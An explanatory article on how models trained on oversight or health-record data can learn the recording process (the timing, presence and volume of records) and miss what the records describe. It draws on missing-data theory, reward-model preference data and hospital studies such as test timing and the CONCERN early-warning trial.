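# When AI systems learn how oversight data was recorded instead of what it describes

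## Records, labels and the theory of missing data

A high white blood cell count can point to an infection or to leukaemia and a low one to failing bone marrow, while doctors usually take a normal count as a good sign. The hour of the test also matters. A normal count at 4 am can signal more danger than an abnormal one at 4 pm, because doctors seldom order blood work in the middle of the night unless the patient looks ill. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) documented this pattern at two Boston hospitals. It distinguishes a test's result, which measures the patient's body, from the timing of the order, which reflects how the hospital works.

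Most records carry two kinds of information. The content signal is the information about the thing the record describes, such as a blood count. The recording signal is the information carried by the fact, timing, amount or manner of recording. It comes from the recording process, which is everything that determines who writes something down, and whether, when, how often and at what length they do so.

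Developers rely heavily on records of this mixed kind to train and check AI systems. These labels, ratings, comparisons, reviews and reports are here called oversight data. A system trained on such data can learn the recording signal instead of the content signal, and its predictions on the available data may look equally good either way. Statisticians have studied incomplete records since long before language models existed, and their theory, which needs five symbols, gives exact conditions under which the recording process matters.

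| Symbol | Meaning | User feedback on an assistant | Comparison of two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | the content of a case | the question and the answer | the prompt and both answers |
| Y* | the true quantity of interest | whether the answer was good | which answer is better |
| Y | the recorded label | thumbs-up or thumbs-down | the rater's choice |
| R | 1 if a label exists, 0 if not | whether the user reacted | whether anyone judged this pair |
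| V | how the recording happened | hour, length of comment, which user | order on the screen, time spent, which rater |

Y and Y* can differ, since a user may well approve a confident answer that is wrong. The theory of missing data mostly ignores this error and deals with the gap between the labelled cases and all cases. In hospital data, R and V often apply to an input, such as a blood test, instead of the label that a model should predict. The algebra is much the same, but the meaning differs in one way. As Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, when a doctor orders no test, nobody intended to collect the value, so the missing value is not an accident or lapse.

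### Rubin's three classes

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes gaps in data. The three classes of missing data that grew out of this work are conditions on a case's propensity, P(R = 1 | X, Y*), which is the probability that a case with content X and true value Y* gets a label. A weighing scale that sometimes gives no reading, an example from *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, can illustrate all three classes.

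Labels are missing completely at random (MCAR) if

P(R = 1 | X, Y*) = P(R = 1).

When labels are missing completely at random, every case has the same chance of being labeled. For example, a scale may fail to record some weights because its battery dies now and then, regardless of what is on it. Grading a random sample of answers guarantees this equal chance.

Labels are missing at random (MAR) if

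P(R = 1 | X, Y*) = P(R = 1 | X).

The chance that a label is recorded may vary, but only with variables the analyst can observe. For example, a scale might fail more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, but the analyst knows which surface was used for each object.

Labels are missing not at random (MNAR) if the propensity still depends on Y* after X is known. For example, if a scale fails more often under heavy objects, some weights are missing partly because they were high. Users who are more likely to click a button after a bad answer also produce MNAR labels.

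The names are misleading, because "missing at random" allows a very uneven pattern of gaps. The class depends on both the mechanism and what the analyst has in X. Suppose the note of which surface each object was weighed on is lost, and the heavier objects were mostly weighed on the soft surface. The scale behaves as before, but its readings are now missing not at random. Adding columns to X is therefore often the easiest fix.

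These conditions determine when the mere existence of a label is informative. By Bayes' rule, labels are missing at random precisely when P(Y* | X, R) = P(Y* | X), so once X is known, learning that a label exists doesn't change the probability of Y*. If labels are missing not at random, it does. For example, a doctor who orders a test at the bedside at 4 am has seen the patient's colour and breathing, which may not be in the chart, so the order gives some information about what the doctor saw. A survey statistician would call this a nuisance to be corrected, but someone who wants the best prediction from the same chart may find it useful.

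Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, note that Rubin's 1976 paper did not contain the phrase "missing completely at random", and that later authors used "missing at random" for two different conditions. They recount an exchange between two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, about an imaginary dataset in which every value happened to be present, although each value's chance of being seen depended on the value itself. Heitjan, considering only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, called the data missing at random. Diggle disagreed because he was considering every pattern the process could have produced. Diggle's stricter reading suits oversight data better, because a recording policy (the rule or habit that drives recording at a given place and time) continues to operate after the first batch of labels has been collected.

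### Ignoring the recording process, or modelling it

Suppose an analyst wants the relation between content and quality, P(Y* | X; θ), where θ stands for its unknown parameters. A second set of parameters, φ, governs recording. A case with a label contributes

P(Y* | X; θ) × P(R = 1 | X, Y*; φ)

to the likelihood, which is the probability of the data regarded as a function of the unknown parameters. If labels are missing at random, Y* drops out of the second factor. For a case without a label, the analyst has to sum over the values that Y* might have had. The θ part then adds up to 1, and only P(R = 0 | X; φ) remains. The whole likelihood splits into one piece that contains θ and another that contains φ, and the analyst can estimate θ from the first piece alone.

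This is what "ignorable" means. Seaman and colleagues explain that the result also requires the two sets of parameters to be distinct, meaning that no value of φ rules out any value of θ; missingness at random is not enough. The Bayesian version requires independent priors. An operator who sets each topic's labelling rate in proportion to its true error rate breaks this condition. The labelling rates are then evidence about errors that an analysis of the labels alone doesn't use.

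A raw average can be wrong even when ignorability holds. Suppose an assistant gives 500 answers about code, of which 80% are good, and writes 500 poems, of which 40% are good. Graders label half of the code answers and a tenth of the poems, choosing at random within each group. They find 200 good answers among 250 and 20 good poems among 50, so the raw average is 220 out of 300, or 73%, while the true rate is 60%. The labels give the right rate within each topic, so weighting the two rates by the topics' real shares recovers the 60%. This correction requires positivity, which means that every relevant kind of case must have some chance of being recorded. If the graders had skipped poems altogether, the labels would contain no information about them, and no weighting could correct the average.

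When labels are missing not at random, the analyst generally has to model values and recording together, and there are two standard ways to factor the joint distribution. A selection model starts from the whole population and adds a rule for who gets recorded:

P(Y*, R | X) = P(Y* | X) × P(R | X, Y*).

A pattern-mixture model starts from the two groups, recorded and unrecorded, and describes each:

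P(Y*, R | X) = P(Y* | X, R) × P(R | X).

*Nonignorable missing data* illustrates selection models and pattern-mixture models with made-up blood pressures. In the selection model, the population averages 150 mmHg, and the chance that a person's pressure is recorded rises from 65% at a pressure of 100 to 100% at 200. These assumptions leave 12.2% of the readings missing. The pattern-mixture model describes the same population as a recorded group with a mean of 151.6 and an unrecorded group with a mean of 138.6. Bayes' rule converts one description into the other. For example, people with a pressure of 100 make up 0.015 of the recorded group and 0.058 of the unrecorded group. Weighting these proportions by group size shows that such people make up about 0.02 of the population and that 65% of them have a recorded reading.

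Selection models and pattern-mixture models are mathematically equivalent, but they require different guesses. In a selection model, the analyst guesses how strongly the chance of recording depends on the value. In a pattern-mixture model, the analyst guesses how far the unrecorded values lie from the recorded ones, which is easier to discuss with a doctor or a product manager. The recorded values can't confirm either guess, because they include none of the unrecorded ones.

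The pattern-mixture form also shows that the error in the recorded average equals the share of unrecorded cases times the gap between the averages for recorded and unrecorded cases. In the blood-pressure example, the error is 0.122 × 13, or about 1.6 mmHg, which hardly matters. If the gap were the same but four fifths of the readings were missing, the error would exceed 10 mmHg. Feedback on AI systems is usually closer to this second case, with most cases unrecorded.

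### Reward models and preference data

Much of the oversight data for language models is used to train a reward model, which learns from human or AI judgments to score another model's outputs. Lambert (2025) describes the basic recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences, train a reward model on them, and adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. A step-level reward model scores each step of a solution, not only its end.

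The commonest format is the pairwise comparison: a prompt, two answers, and a mark for the better one. People find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to put a number on either. To get from choices to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(a) and r(b) are the reward model's scores for two answers to the same prompt. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 point gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. In training, the loss for each pair is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). This is about 0.13 if the model scores the winner 2 points higher, and about 2.13 if it scores the loser 2 points higher. Training therefore moves the scores towards values that make the recorded choices likely.

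The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to one prompt changes nothing observable, so the comparisons cannot fix absolute scores, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. Even the estimated differences depend on the formula being roughly right, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists ways in which it fails. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Raters also have different tastes, and pairwise choices alone are not enough to identify the mixture of tastes that produced them.

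The recorded choice is a judgment made under particular conditions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions instructions, cultural context and time pressure, and notes that a rater may choose the longer answer because it looks more helpful. In the notation above, Y depends on V as well as on Y*. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for one such influence, the order in which the answers appear.

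Frauen and colleagues also explicitly treat comparisons as a missing-data problem. There is a preference for each prompt and pair of models, and a selection indicator, the R in the notation above, shows whether that preference was collected. They assume missingness at random and positivity, so that the observed comparisons can stand in for the missing ones. An operator can make the first assumption true by drawing pairs with a rule that depends only on the prompt, but missingness at random is much harder to believe when users decide whether to vote.

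A related difficulty is that different people vote on different answers. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like them, while laypeople ask other questions and see other answers. A reward model fitted to the pooled votes cannot separate a general liking for jargon from one found only among the people who received it.

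Human preferences are now one source of reward among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two others: automatic checks, mostly in mathematics and coding, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model applies to an answer. Checking an answer against a known solution avoids errors from tired or hurried raters, but it still has a recording process, because somebody chose the problems. Tasks without a checkable solution never receive this kind of label, which violates positivity, the assumption that every task has some chance of being labeled.

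### A running example

An assistant shows its users 1,000 answers. Users react to 200 of them with a thumb up or down, and 160 of the reactions are positive. The other 800 answers draw no reaction.

In symbols, R = 1 for 200 of the 1,000 cases, and Y is positive for 160 of those. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) set up the problem in the same way for deployed language models in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. They say feedback rates are often below a few percent, so the 20% rate in this example is high. The 80% share of positive reactions estimates quality only among answers that drew a reaction. To report that 800 of the 1,000 answers were good, an operator has to assume that the silent users would have voted like the others.

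Morandi and Viswanathan expect people to react when something delighted them or, far more often, when something broke. The 80% figure is too low if people rate mainly out of annoyance, because the unrated answers were then better than the rated ones, and too high if people click mainly to say thank you. Since 800 of the 1,000 answers were unrated, the rule from the blood-pressure example puts the error at four fifths of the gap between the rated and the unrated answers, and nobody has measured that gap. Some of the 160 thumbs-up may also belong to answers that were wrong but sounded right, so the ratings don't establish how many of the 1,000 answers were good.

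## Measurement frequency, charting intensity and note length in medical records

Hospitals often know what happened to patients who weren't given a particular test, because they can match names against death registers. Researchers can therefore compare the outcomes of patients who have a certain kind of record with those of patients who lack it, and measure how much the existence of the record reveals about the outcome. An operator who counts thumbs-up votes can't make this comparison, because they can't tell how good the unrated answers were.

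### Informative presence and informative observation

Sisk and colleagues define two ways in which recording can carry information about a patient. Informative presence means that the presence or absence of data at a given time says something about the patient's health. Let H stand for the patient's state of health, X for the rest of the chart, and R = 1 if the record exists. Sisk and colleagues treat informative presence as a case of data missing not at random, so the record's existence must add something that X doesn't already contain:

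P(H | X, R = 1) ≠ P(H | X, R = 0).

Informative observation concerns repeated records. It means that the timing, frequency or intensity of a patient's measurements says something about how the patient's health is changing. If λ(t) is the rate at which measurements happen at time t, and H(t) is the state of health at that moment, the condition is

λ(t | past records, H(t)) ≠ λ(t | past records).

For example, two patients may have identical charts up to noon, but the sicker one is more likely to have blood taken at noon.

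Sisk and colleagues illustrate informative presence with two patients' blood pressure. One patient's pressure was recorded once, at its peak, while the other's stayed normal and was never recorded. An average of the recorded values would use only the peak. They illustrate informative observation with two patients from MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care records. The patient with higher and more variable blood glucose had many more glucose measurements. A modeller can turn either pattern into a column of data, such as a 0 or 1 for whether anyone measured bilirubin, or a count of bilirubin tests in the first 24 hours of intensive care. Of the 36 methods papers that Sisk and colleagues reviewed, 24 used such columns.

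A blank in a chart can have several causes. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) mentions values that someone observed but didn't record, tests that nobody could perform, and tests that nobody thought necessary. An observed value might still turn up in a paper note, but a test that nobody ordered has no result, and a statistician can only estimate what it would have shown. That blank usually reflects a judgment that the patient didn't need the test. Software that fills every blank with a plausible number, without marking which ones it filled, erases the evidence of that judgment.

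A patient may have no test because the doctor was reassured or because the patient couldn't get to a clinic, so a missing result does not always mean the patient was well. Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues (2024), in *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, observe that health records document what happened and when, but not why.

### Visits, tests and the illness itself

A glucose value appears in an outpatient's chart only if the patient comes to the clinic and someone there orders the test. *A new statistical approach for joint modeling of longitudinal outcomes* (Du, Shi and Mukherjee, 2025) and *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects* (Yang, Shi and Mukherjee, 2026) give each of these steps its own equation and add a third for the course of the illness. Both papers use "informative presence" for the visits and "informative observation"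 for the decision to measure. Sisk and colleagues, whose usage is adopted here, define the terms differently.

In the model of Yang and colleagues, each patient has a hidden tendency U, which stands for everything unrecorded that affects all three processes, such as frailty or access to care. U follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With one random shift per patient in each process, the equations are roughly:

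visit rate at time t = λ₀(t) × exp(γ·X + σU)

P(test | visit at time t) = Φ(α·X + δU + q)

Y(t) = β₀(t) + β·X + θU + b + ε

Here Y(t) is the substance's true level in the blood, X stands for recorded facts such as age and diagnoses (each equation may use different ones), and Φ converts a number into a probability between 0 and 1. The terms q and b are further differences between patients, and ε is measurement error. The numbers σ, δ and θ determine how strongly the hidden tendency affects visits, testing and the blood level. If δ is 0, testing at a visit depends only on recorded facts, and the tests are missing at random. Du and colleagues' earlier model in effect assumes this, because its testing equation contains no hidden term.

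In an invented example with σ = δ = 0.5, a patient with U = 0 gets a glucose test at 9% of visits. A patient with U = 1 visits 1.65 times as often and gets the test at 20% of visits. The two steps multiply, so this patient contributes about 3.7 times as many glucose values. If half of all patients have U = 0 and a glucose level of 100, and the other half have U = 1 and a level of 120, the true average is 110, but the recorded values average about 116.

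Real charts have gaps at both steps. Yang and colleagues used records from All of Us, a large US research programme. Of 206,013 participants, 93.5% had at least one outpatient visit between January 2018 and October 2023, but only about half of those with a visit had any glucose value. Patients with at least one glucose value had a median of 38 visits and 3 glucose measurements, and the median share of visits with a measurement was 9.1%. Only 0.4% of patients with a visit had a value for CA125, a cancer marker that doctors order when they have a specific suspicion. Du and colleagues found a similar gap among 26,442 patients in Michigan, of whom 90.5% had a visit and 40.8% had a glucose measurement.

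The amount of data in a patient's chart varies with neighbourhood income as well as illness. In the All of Us data, among people without diabetes, those with chronic disease had about 2.6 times the visit rate of those with none. But people from richer areas also visited more, by about 13 to 16% for each standard deviation of neighbourhood income, and were more likely to get glucose and white-cell tests at a visit. A model that treats many records as a sign of poor health will therefore overestimate illness in some well-served patients and underestimate it in some poorly served ones.

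Separating visits from tests matters because correcting for only one can make an estimate worse. In one of Yang and colleagues' simulations, the true effect was −0.5. An ordinary model that corrected for neither was off by 0.19. Several methods that corrected only for irregular visits were off by about 0.51, which put their estimates near zero, because they attributed the uneven testing to the visits. The full model was almost exactly right, but the simulation used the kind of shared hidden tendency that the model assumes.

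Results from real patients are harder to judge. For HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, the ordinary model estimated levels about 11% lower for each standard deviation increase in neighbourhood income, and the full model estimated them about 22% lower. A fall of 22% would take a patient from 7%, which is in the diabetic range, to about 5.4%, which is normal. That seems a large effect for a moderate difference in neighbourhood income, and there was no complete set of HbA1c values to check it against. The records do show that visits and tests are uneven, but the size of the correction for this depends much more on the model's assumptions.

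### Timing against results for 272 laboratory tests

Agniel and colleagues made the largest direct comparison of a recording signal with a content signal. They studied 669,452 people who had at least one encounter with Brigham and Women's Hospital or Massachusetts General Hospital between 28 July 2005 and 27 July 2006, excluding patients over 89 and those of unknown age or sex. The outcome was whether the hospitals' records listed the patient as alive on 27 July 2009, three years after the period ended.

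The study covered 272 tests: all those, except HIV tests, that had numeric results and that at least 1,000 patients had received during the year. For each patient and each type of test, the researchers picked one order at random and looked up the previous order of the same test, as far back as 2001. This gave them about 8.9 million observations.

The researchers first predicted survival from age, sex, race and whether a test had been ordered, without using its result. After a strict correction for the number of comparisons, having an order was statistically significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). For 211 of these tests, patients with an order were more likely to die, with some of the strongest associations for blood gases. For the other 22, patients with an order were more likely to survive. These included cholesterol tests and the prostate test PSA, which doctors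 at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. The presence of a record can thus be a good or a bad sign, depending on why people usually create it.

Agniel and colleagues then compared two sets of predictors. One contained the test's value and any flag marking it as high or low. The other contained the hour and weekday of the order and the time since the previous test. They could fit models with two consecutive tests for 210 of the 272 test types. For 36 of these, neither set improved on age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of the other 174 (68%, or 56% of all 210), and the result predicted it better for the remaining 56.

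The best model used both sets of predictors for 127 of the 210 tests. Among single predictors, the gap between tests was best for 76 tests, the value for 56 and the hour for 47. When the researchers used only one order per patient, so that there was no gap to measure, the value was the best single predictor for 106 of 248 tests and the hour for 104. Much of timing's advantage therefore seems to come from how soon doctors repeated a test. When the researchers repeated the analysis with readmission within 30 days as the outcome, timing predicted it better than the value did for 56 of 70 tests.

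Results did better than timing for some tests that doctors order to answer a specific question, such as troponin, which indicates damage to the heart muscle, and lactate, which can rise when tissues lack oxygen. Timing did better for many common tests, including glucose, sodium, potassium and creatinine. A likely reason is that doctors order common tests for both healthy and very sick people, so the circumstances of the order vary widely, whereas they order troponin almost only for patients they are already worried about.

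### The white blood cell count

During the year, 34% of the patients had a white blood cell count. Their three-year survival was 92.9%, against 95.0% for the whole group. They were also older, with a mean age of 47.7 compared with 43.8, but after adjustment for age, sex and race, their odds of death were still 1.45 times as high as those of patients without a count.

Survival also varied with the test result, from 94.3% with a normal count to 87.9% with a high one and 86.7% with a low one. But when Agniel and colleagues compared normal counts taken at worrying times with abnormal counts taken at ordinary times, the survival advantage of a normal count disappeared or reversed.

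| Timing compared | Survival with a normal count | Survival with a low count | Survival with a high count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour: normal at 4 am, abnormal at 4 pm | 85.4% | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| Weekday: normal on Sunday, abnormal on Wednesday | 87.8% | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Gap: normal less than a day after the last count, abnormal after at least a year | 78.9% | 97.4% | 95.3% |

The gap between tests made the largest difference. About 21% of patients died within the follow-up period if their blood count was normal but taken less than a day after the previous one, compared with under 5% if it was abnormal but taken a year or more after the previous one. Doctors seldom repeat a blood count within a day unless they think the patient is ill, and a patient who hasn't needed one for a year is probably in fair health, even if the new count is slightly abnormal.

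The hour of a test is associated with survival partly because of where the patient was. Early-morning tests are much more likely to come from people already admitted to hospital, who are sicker than people who visit a clinic in the afternoon. The researchers found that whether someone was an inpatient, outpatient or emergency patient explained some of the association, but not all of it. They suggest that the schedules of clinics, staff and laboratories may account for some of the rest. Some substances in the blood also rise and fall over the day, so biology may explain a small part of the association too.

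Kervezee and colleagues write that hospitals typically take blood for laboratory tests in the early morning. A 4 am order may therefore reflect either a doctor's alarm or the ordinary morning round, and the time stamp is the same. The researchers propose that health affects both the time of a test and the patient's outcome. If so, abnormal results should be more common at hours when few people get tested, but they present this as a theory and say that the true relationship is unknown.

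The Boston study used deliberately simple models, which were enough for its aim of comparing test timing with test results. Each model used one type of test and left out diagnoses, drugs and smoking, so the study doesn't show that timing would predict better than everything else in a full chart. A model with many results might recover some of the information in the timing of a single test. Agniel and colleagues also pooled data from the two hospitals and warn that a model built on those hospitals' timing patterns might be useful only there.

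Earlier studies that Agniel and colleagues cite mostly point the same way. Patients with kidney failure were more likely than healthier patients to have creatinine measured between 10 pm and 6 am. In a study of 70 laboratory tests and 14,000 patients, the time between tests provided information beyond the results themselves. A study of diagnosis codes, however, found that their timing had relatively little predictive value. Agniel and colleagues suggest that clinicians' test orders may reveal more of their thinking than the diagnoses they finally enter.

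### How much data sick patients have

Charts also differ in how much data they contain. Measuring how this relates to health is difficult because most scores of a patient's health come from the chart itself, and a chart with little data can make a sick person look well. Rusanov and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using a grade that anaesthetists give each patient before a procedure. The grade runs from 1, a normal healthy patient, to 4, a patient whose severe disease is a constant threat to life. The study left out two further grades, for dying and brain-dead patients. Anaesthetists base the grade partly on the chart, but they also examine the patient and may talk to relatives or other doctors.

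The researchers randomly selected 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia at three New York hospitals and counted the days in the preceding year on which each patient had a laboratory result or a medication order. After adjustment for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure and type of admission, grade 4 patients had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as grade 1 patients, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. The number of days with laboratory results rose with each grade. Grade 2 patients had 1.47 times as many as grade 1 patients, and grade 3 patients had 3.38 times as many.

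Researchers often require a minimum amount of data per patient, such as two creatinine values, which makes sicker patients more likely to enter the dataset. A quarter of the patients in this sample had no laboratory results at all in the preceding year, and over half had no medication orders. Requiring either would have excluded healthy people more often than ill ones. Rusanov and colleagues mention another study in which only 59.7% of 122,270 otherwise eligible patients had enough data.

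The figures also contain an exception. Patients in the category for pregnancy and childbirth averaged 6.3 days with laboratory results, compared with 5.2 for patients with diseases of the heart and circulation. Pregnant women get many scheduled tests even when they are well. A large volume of records can therefore result from either routine scheduling or illness, and a model given only the volume can't distinguish between them.

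### Nurses' charting and the CONCERN trial

Nurses decide many times a day how closely to watch a patient and how much to write down. Hospital policy usually sets a minimum, and a worried nurse does more. Agniel and colleagues cite a study in which patients whose nurses recorded vital signs more often were more likely to suffer a cardiac arrest. The extra charting presumably reflected the nurses' concern, since measuring vital signs doesn't cause cardiac arrest.

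CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) is an early-warning system that calculates a risk score from such habits. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, a paper on the system's design, explains why it was built. With paper charts, a nurse could put a coloured note on the front or circle a number in red. Electronic charts have nothing that stands out in the same way, and colleagues rarely look at the comments nurses enter.

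Every hour, CONCERN processes the past 24 hours of a patient's record and estimates the risk of deterioration over the next 24. It displays the result as a green, yellow or red icon in the list of patients that nurses and doctors see when they log in. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) gives examples of the patterns it uses:

- A nurse checks vital signs every 2 hours, although the ward's policy requires a check only every 6.
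- A nurse withholds a scheduled heart drug because the patient's pulse has fallen to around 60 from a usual 90.
- A nurse makes an assessment at an hour when nurses don't normally make one.

The developers trained the model to predict events such as death, cardiac arrest, sepsis and transfer to intensive care, using 217,166 hospital stays from 2015 to 2019. A transfer is partly a decision by staff, so the model learned in part to predict what staff would do when they were worried. That may still be useful to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed that a nurse is worried.

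Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested whether showing the score to staff helped patients. The trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, took place in four hospitals from two health systems in the north-eastern United States. A computer assigned 37 wards and intensive-care units to display the score and 37 to continue as usual. Each health system took part for a year, one starting in October 2020 and the other in October 2021. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays and excluded patients in palliative care and those with do-not-resuscitate orders.

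| Outcome | With the score (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death as the first counted event | 181 | 265 | 36% lower risk |
| Average length of stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours | about 9% shorter |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 25% higher risk |
| Cardiac arrest | – | – | no significant difference |
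| Readmission within 30 days | – | – | no significant difference |

The trial's abstract says length of stay fell by 11.2%, but the adjusted ratio of 0.914 and the average hours both imply 8.6%. The sepsis result was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the reduction in deaths was clear, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 47% lower risk. NEJM Journal Watch reports mortality of 0.55% with the score and 0.95% without it, or about one death prevented for every 250 patients on wards using the score.

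The rise in unplanned transfers is the main unfavourable result. Rossetti and colleagues argue that early transfer gives doctors a chance to act in time, so the extra transfers may help explain the fall in deaths. But intensive-care beds are expensive and scarce, and some of those transfers may have been unnecessary.

The extra transfers could also explain part of the fall in deaths, because the analysis counted only each patient's first event. Someone who moved to intensive care unexpectedly and died there a week later counted as a transfer. The 0.55% and 0.95% are these first-event deaths as a share of stays. The extra transfers amount to about 0.18% of stays, less than half of the 0.40-point fall in deaths, so they can't account for all of it. Counting all deaths in hospital, including those after a transfer or sepsis, would measure the benefit more convincingly.

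The trial is strong evidence that a score built on charting habits can be useful to staff. It is weaker evidence about what charting adds to other data, because no group of wards received a similar score based only on vital signs and laboratory results. The original protocol allowed the model to be updated every three months, in case nurses began to chart differently once a program was using their records. After an interim analysis at the first site, the researchers kept the same version throughout.

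### The length of clinical notes

Frequent tests mark sick patients, but there is little direct evidence that note length predicts death or readmission. There is much better evidence about what makes notes long, and many of the causes have little to do with the patient.

*Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* analysed notes at OHSU, an academic medical centre, from 2009 to 2018. With other factors held constant, notes grew by 2.4% a year, or about 24% over the nine years. Doctors in training wrote notes 26% longer than those of other authors. Notes were 32% longer for new patients than for returning ones, and 28% longer for visits billed at level 4 than for those at level 3. The billing difference is hard to interpret, because a higher level can mean a more complicated patient but also gives the doctor a reason to document more.

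Copying also lengthens notes. In the same study, each additional percentage point of copied text was associated with a note about 1.5% longer. *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* examined 4,938 notes from 1,000 hospital admissions and found an average length of 886 words, about two thirds of them in the doctor's assessment and plan. Doctors commonly copied the previous day's assessment into the new note and added to it. Where they do this, notes get longer with each day in hospital. A model could then associate long notes with long stays when note length mostly reflects how many days the patient has already been there.

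*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact*, a 2026 study of notes from an intensive-care unit, comes closest to testing note length against outcomes. Notes by doctors in training had a median length of 10,690 characters, compared with 1,922 for those by senior doctors. The number of errors in a note was not associated with its length or with how long the patient stayed in hospital. Errors about when something happened were slightly more common later in a stay (a correlation of 0.15) and in notes with more copied text (0.22). Both correlations are weak and concern errors in notes, so they don't show that a longer note predicts a worse outcome.

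The number of notes has changed even more than their length. *Call me Dr Ishmael* counted the notes already on file when patients arrived at an emergency department, across 730,968 visits. The median rose from 5 notes in 2006 to 359 in 2022, and the median number of words rose from 1,735 to 58,662. Sicker patients can't explain a 70-fold increase in notes. A model trained on charts from several years could infer the year of a visit from the amount of text, and then associate that year with anything else that changed over the same period.

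### Models pretrained on health records

Developers now pretrain large models on health records much as they pretrain language models on text. They turn each chart into a sequence of diagnoses, orders and results, and train the model to predict hidden or later entries. For a laboratory test, the probability of the next entry has two parts:

P(test and result | past) = P(test | past) × P(result | test, past).

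Which test an entry records depends on the hospital's ordering habits, so a model that predicts whole entries well must learn something about those habits. The model could still rely on them a lot or a little when someone later uses it to predict, say, kidney failure, and few studies have measured this directly.

Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, argues that pretraining on raw records risks building recording habits into the model and passing them on to every later use. Doctors skip tests they consider unnecessary, and some diagnoses appear only when billing requires them, so a model may learn an insurer's rules as though they were facts about disease. The paper is a perspective and includes no experiment measuring the effect.

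Other researchers want their models to learn the pattern of measurement. *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series* (Mehdizavareh, Santangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 model, AID-MAE, that distinguishes values missing from the original record from values that its developers hid for training. Mehdizavareh and colleagues' own model also learns when tests are done. They divided each hospital stay into four-hour periods and made two tables for 13 common laboratory tests, one with the results and one with a 1 or 0 for whether each result existed. They trained one network to generate artificial patients with both tables, so that the pattern of testing matched the results. They then trained a second network on these artificial patients to predict values that they had hidden. Its inputs included how many times each test had appeared, how long ago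 it last appeared, and the pattern of testing nearby.

The model was trained on 8,267 stays from MIMIC and tested on other MIMIC stays and on eICU, a separate intensive-care database, without retraining. It had the lowest error of the methods compared in every setting. Its normalised error was 0.193 for filling gaps in MIMIC and 0.297 for forecasting later values in eICU. These two figures come from different tasks as well as different databases, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the error increases when the model is used at another hospital.

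The result shows that a model given the pattern of testing can still predict well elsewhere, but the overall scores don't separate the effect of that pattern from the effect of the new training method. The researchers hid known results and compared the model's predictions with them, so the scores cover only values that hospitals measured, and the accuracy of the model's guesses about tests that no doctor ordered remains unknown.

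## When relying on the recording process is a fault

A model can predict patients' outcomes from test results, doctors' ordering habits or both, and you can't tell which from its accuracy alone. It relies on the recording process if its output would change had staff recorded the same case differently.

### A definition by intervention

Let S stand for the full state of a case, which in the earlier notation means its content X and its true quality or outcome Y* together. Let f be the model's output. For cases in state s, changing V from v to v′ shifts the average output by

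D(s) = E[f | S = s, do(V = v′)] − E[f | S = s, do(V = v)].

Here do(V = v) means someone sets V from outside, for example by tossing a coin, instead of leaving it to the doctor or user. The model relies on the recording signal if D(s) is nonzero for some state s. Replacing V with R gives the definition for the existence of a record.

An invented model estimates a patient's risk of death. It starts from −4, adds 1 if the white blood cell count is abnormal, adds 1.5 if staff drew the blood at 4 am, and converts the total into a probability with the function σ from the Bradley–Terry formula. A patient with a normal count at 4 pm gets a risk of 1.8%. If a coin toss moves the same patient's test to 4 am and the count is still normal, the risk becomes 7.6%. D is 5.8 percentage points, twice the 2.9 points that an abnormal count adds at 4 pm.

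Comparing patients who happened to have their tests at different hours isn't enough. Suppose a second model has no 4 am term, and 60% of counts are abnormal at 4 am but only 20% at 4 pm. The model's D is zero, but its average output is 3.6% at 4 am and 2.4% at 4 pm because the 4 am patients are sicker.

Varying only whether a test was ordered is harder, because an order normally produces a result, and a good model should respond to the result. One way to isolate the order is to look at the model's output while the order is visible and the result is still pending. Deleting the column that marks who had a test may not help, because analysts often fill in a missing result with a code such as −1. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) points out that this code itself shows exactly which patients had no test. The paper also proves that when ordering depends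 on the level of the substance being measured, a single dataset can't separate the information the result gives about the outcome from the information the order gives. D therefore describes an experiment, and existing charts may not be enough to determine its result.

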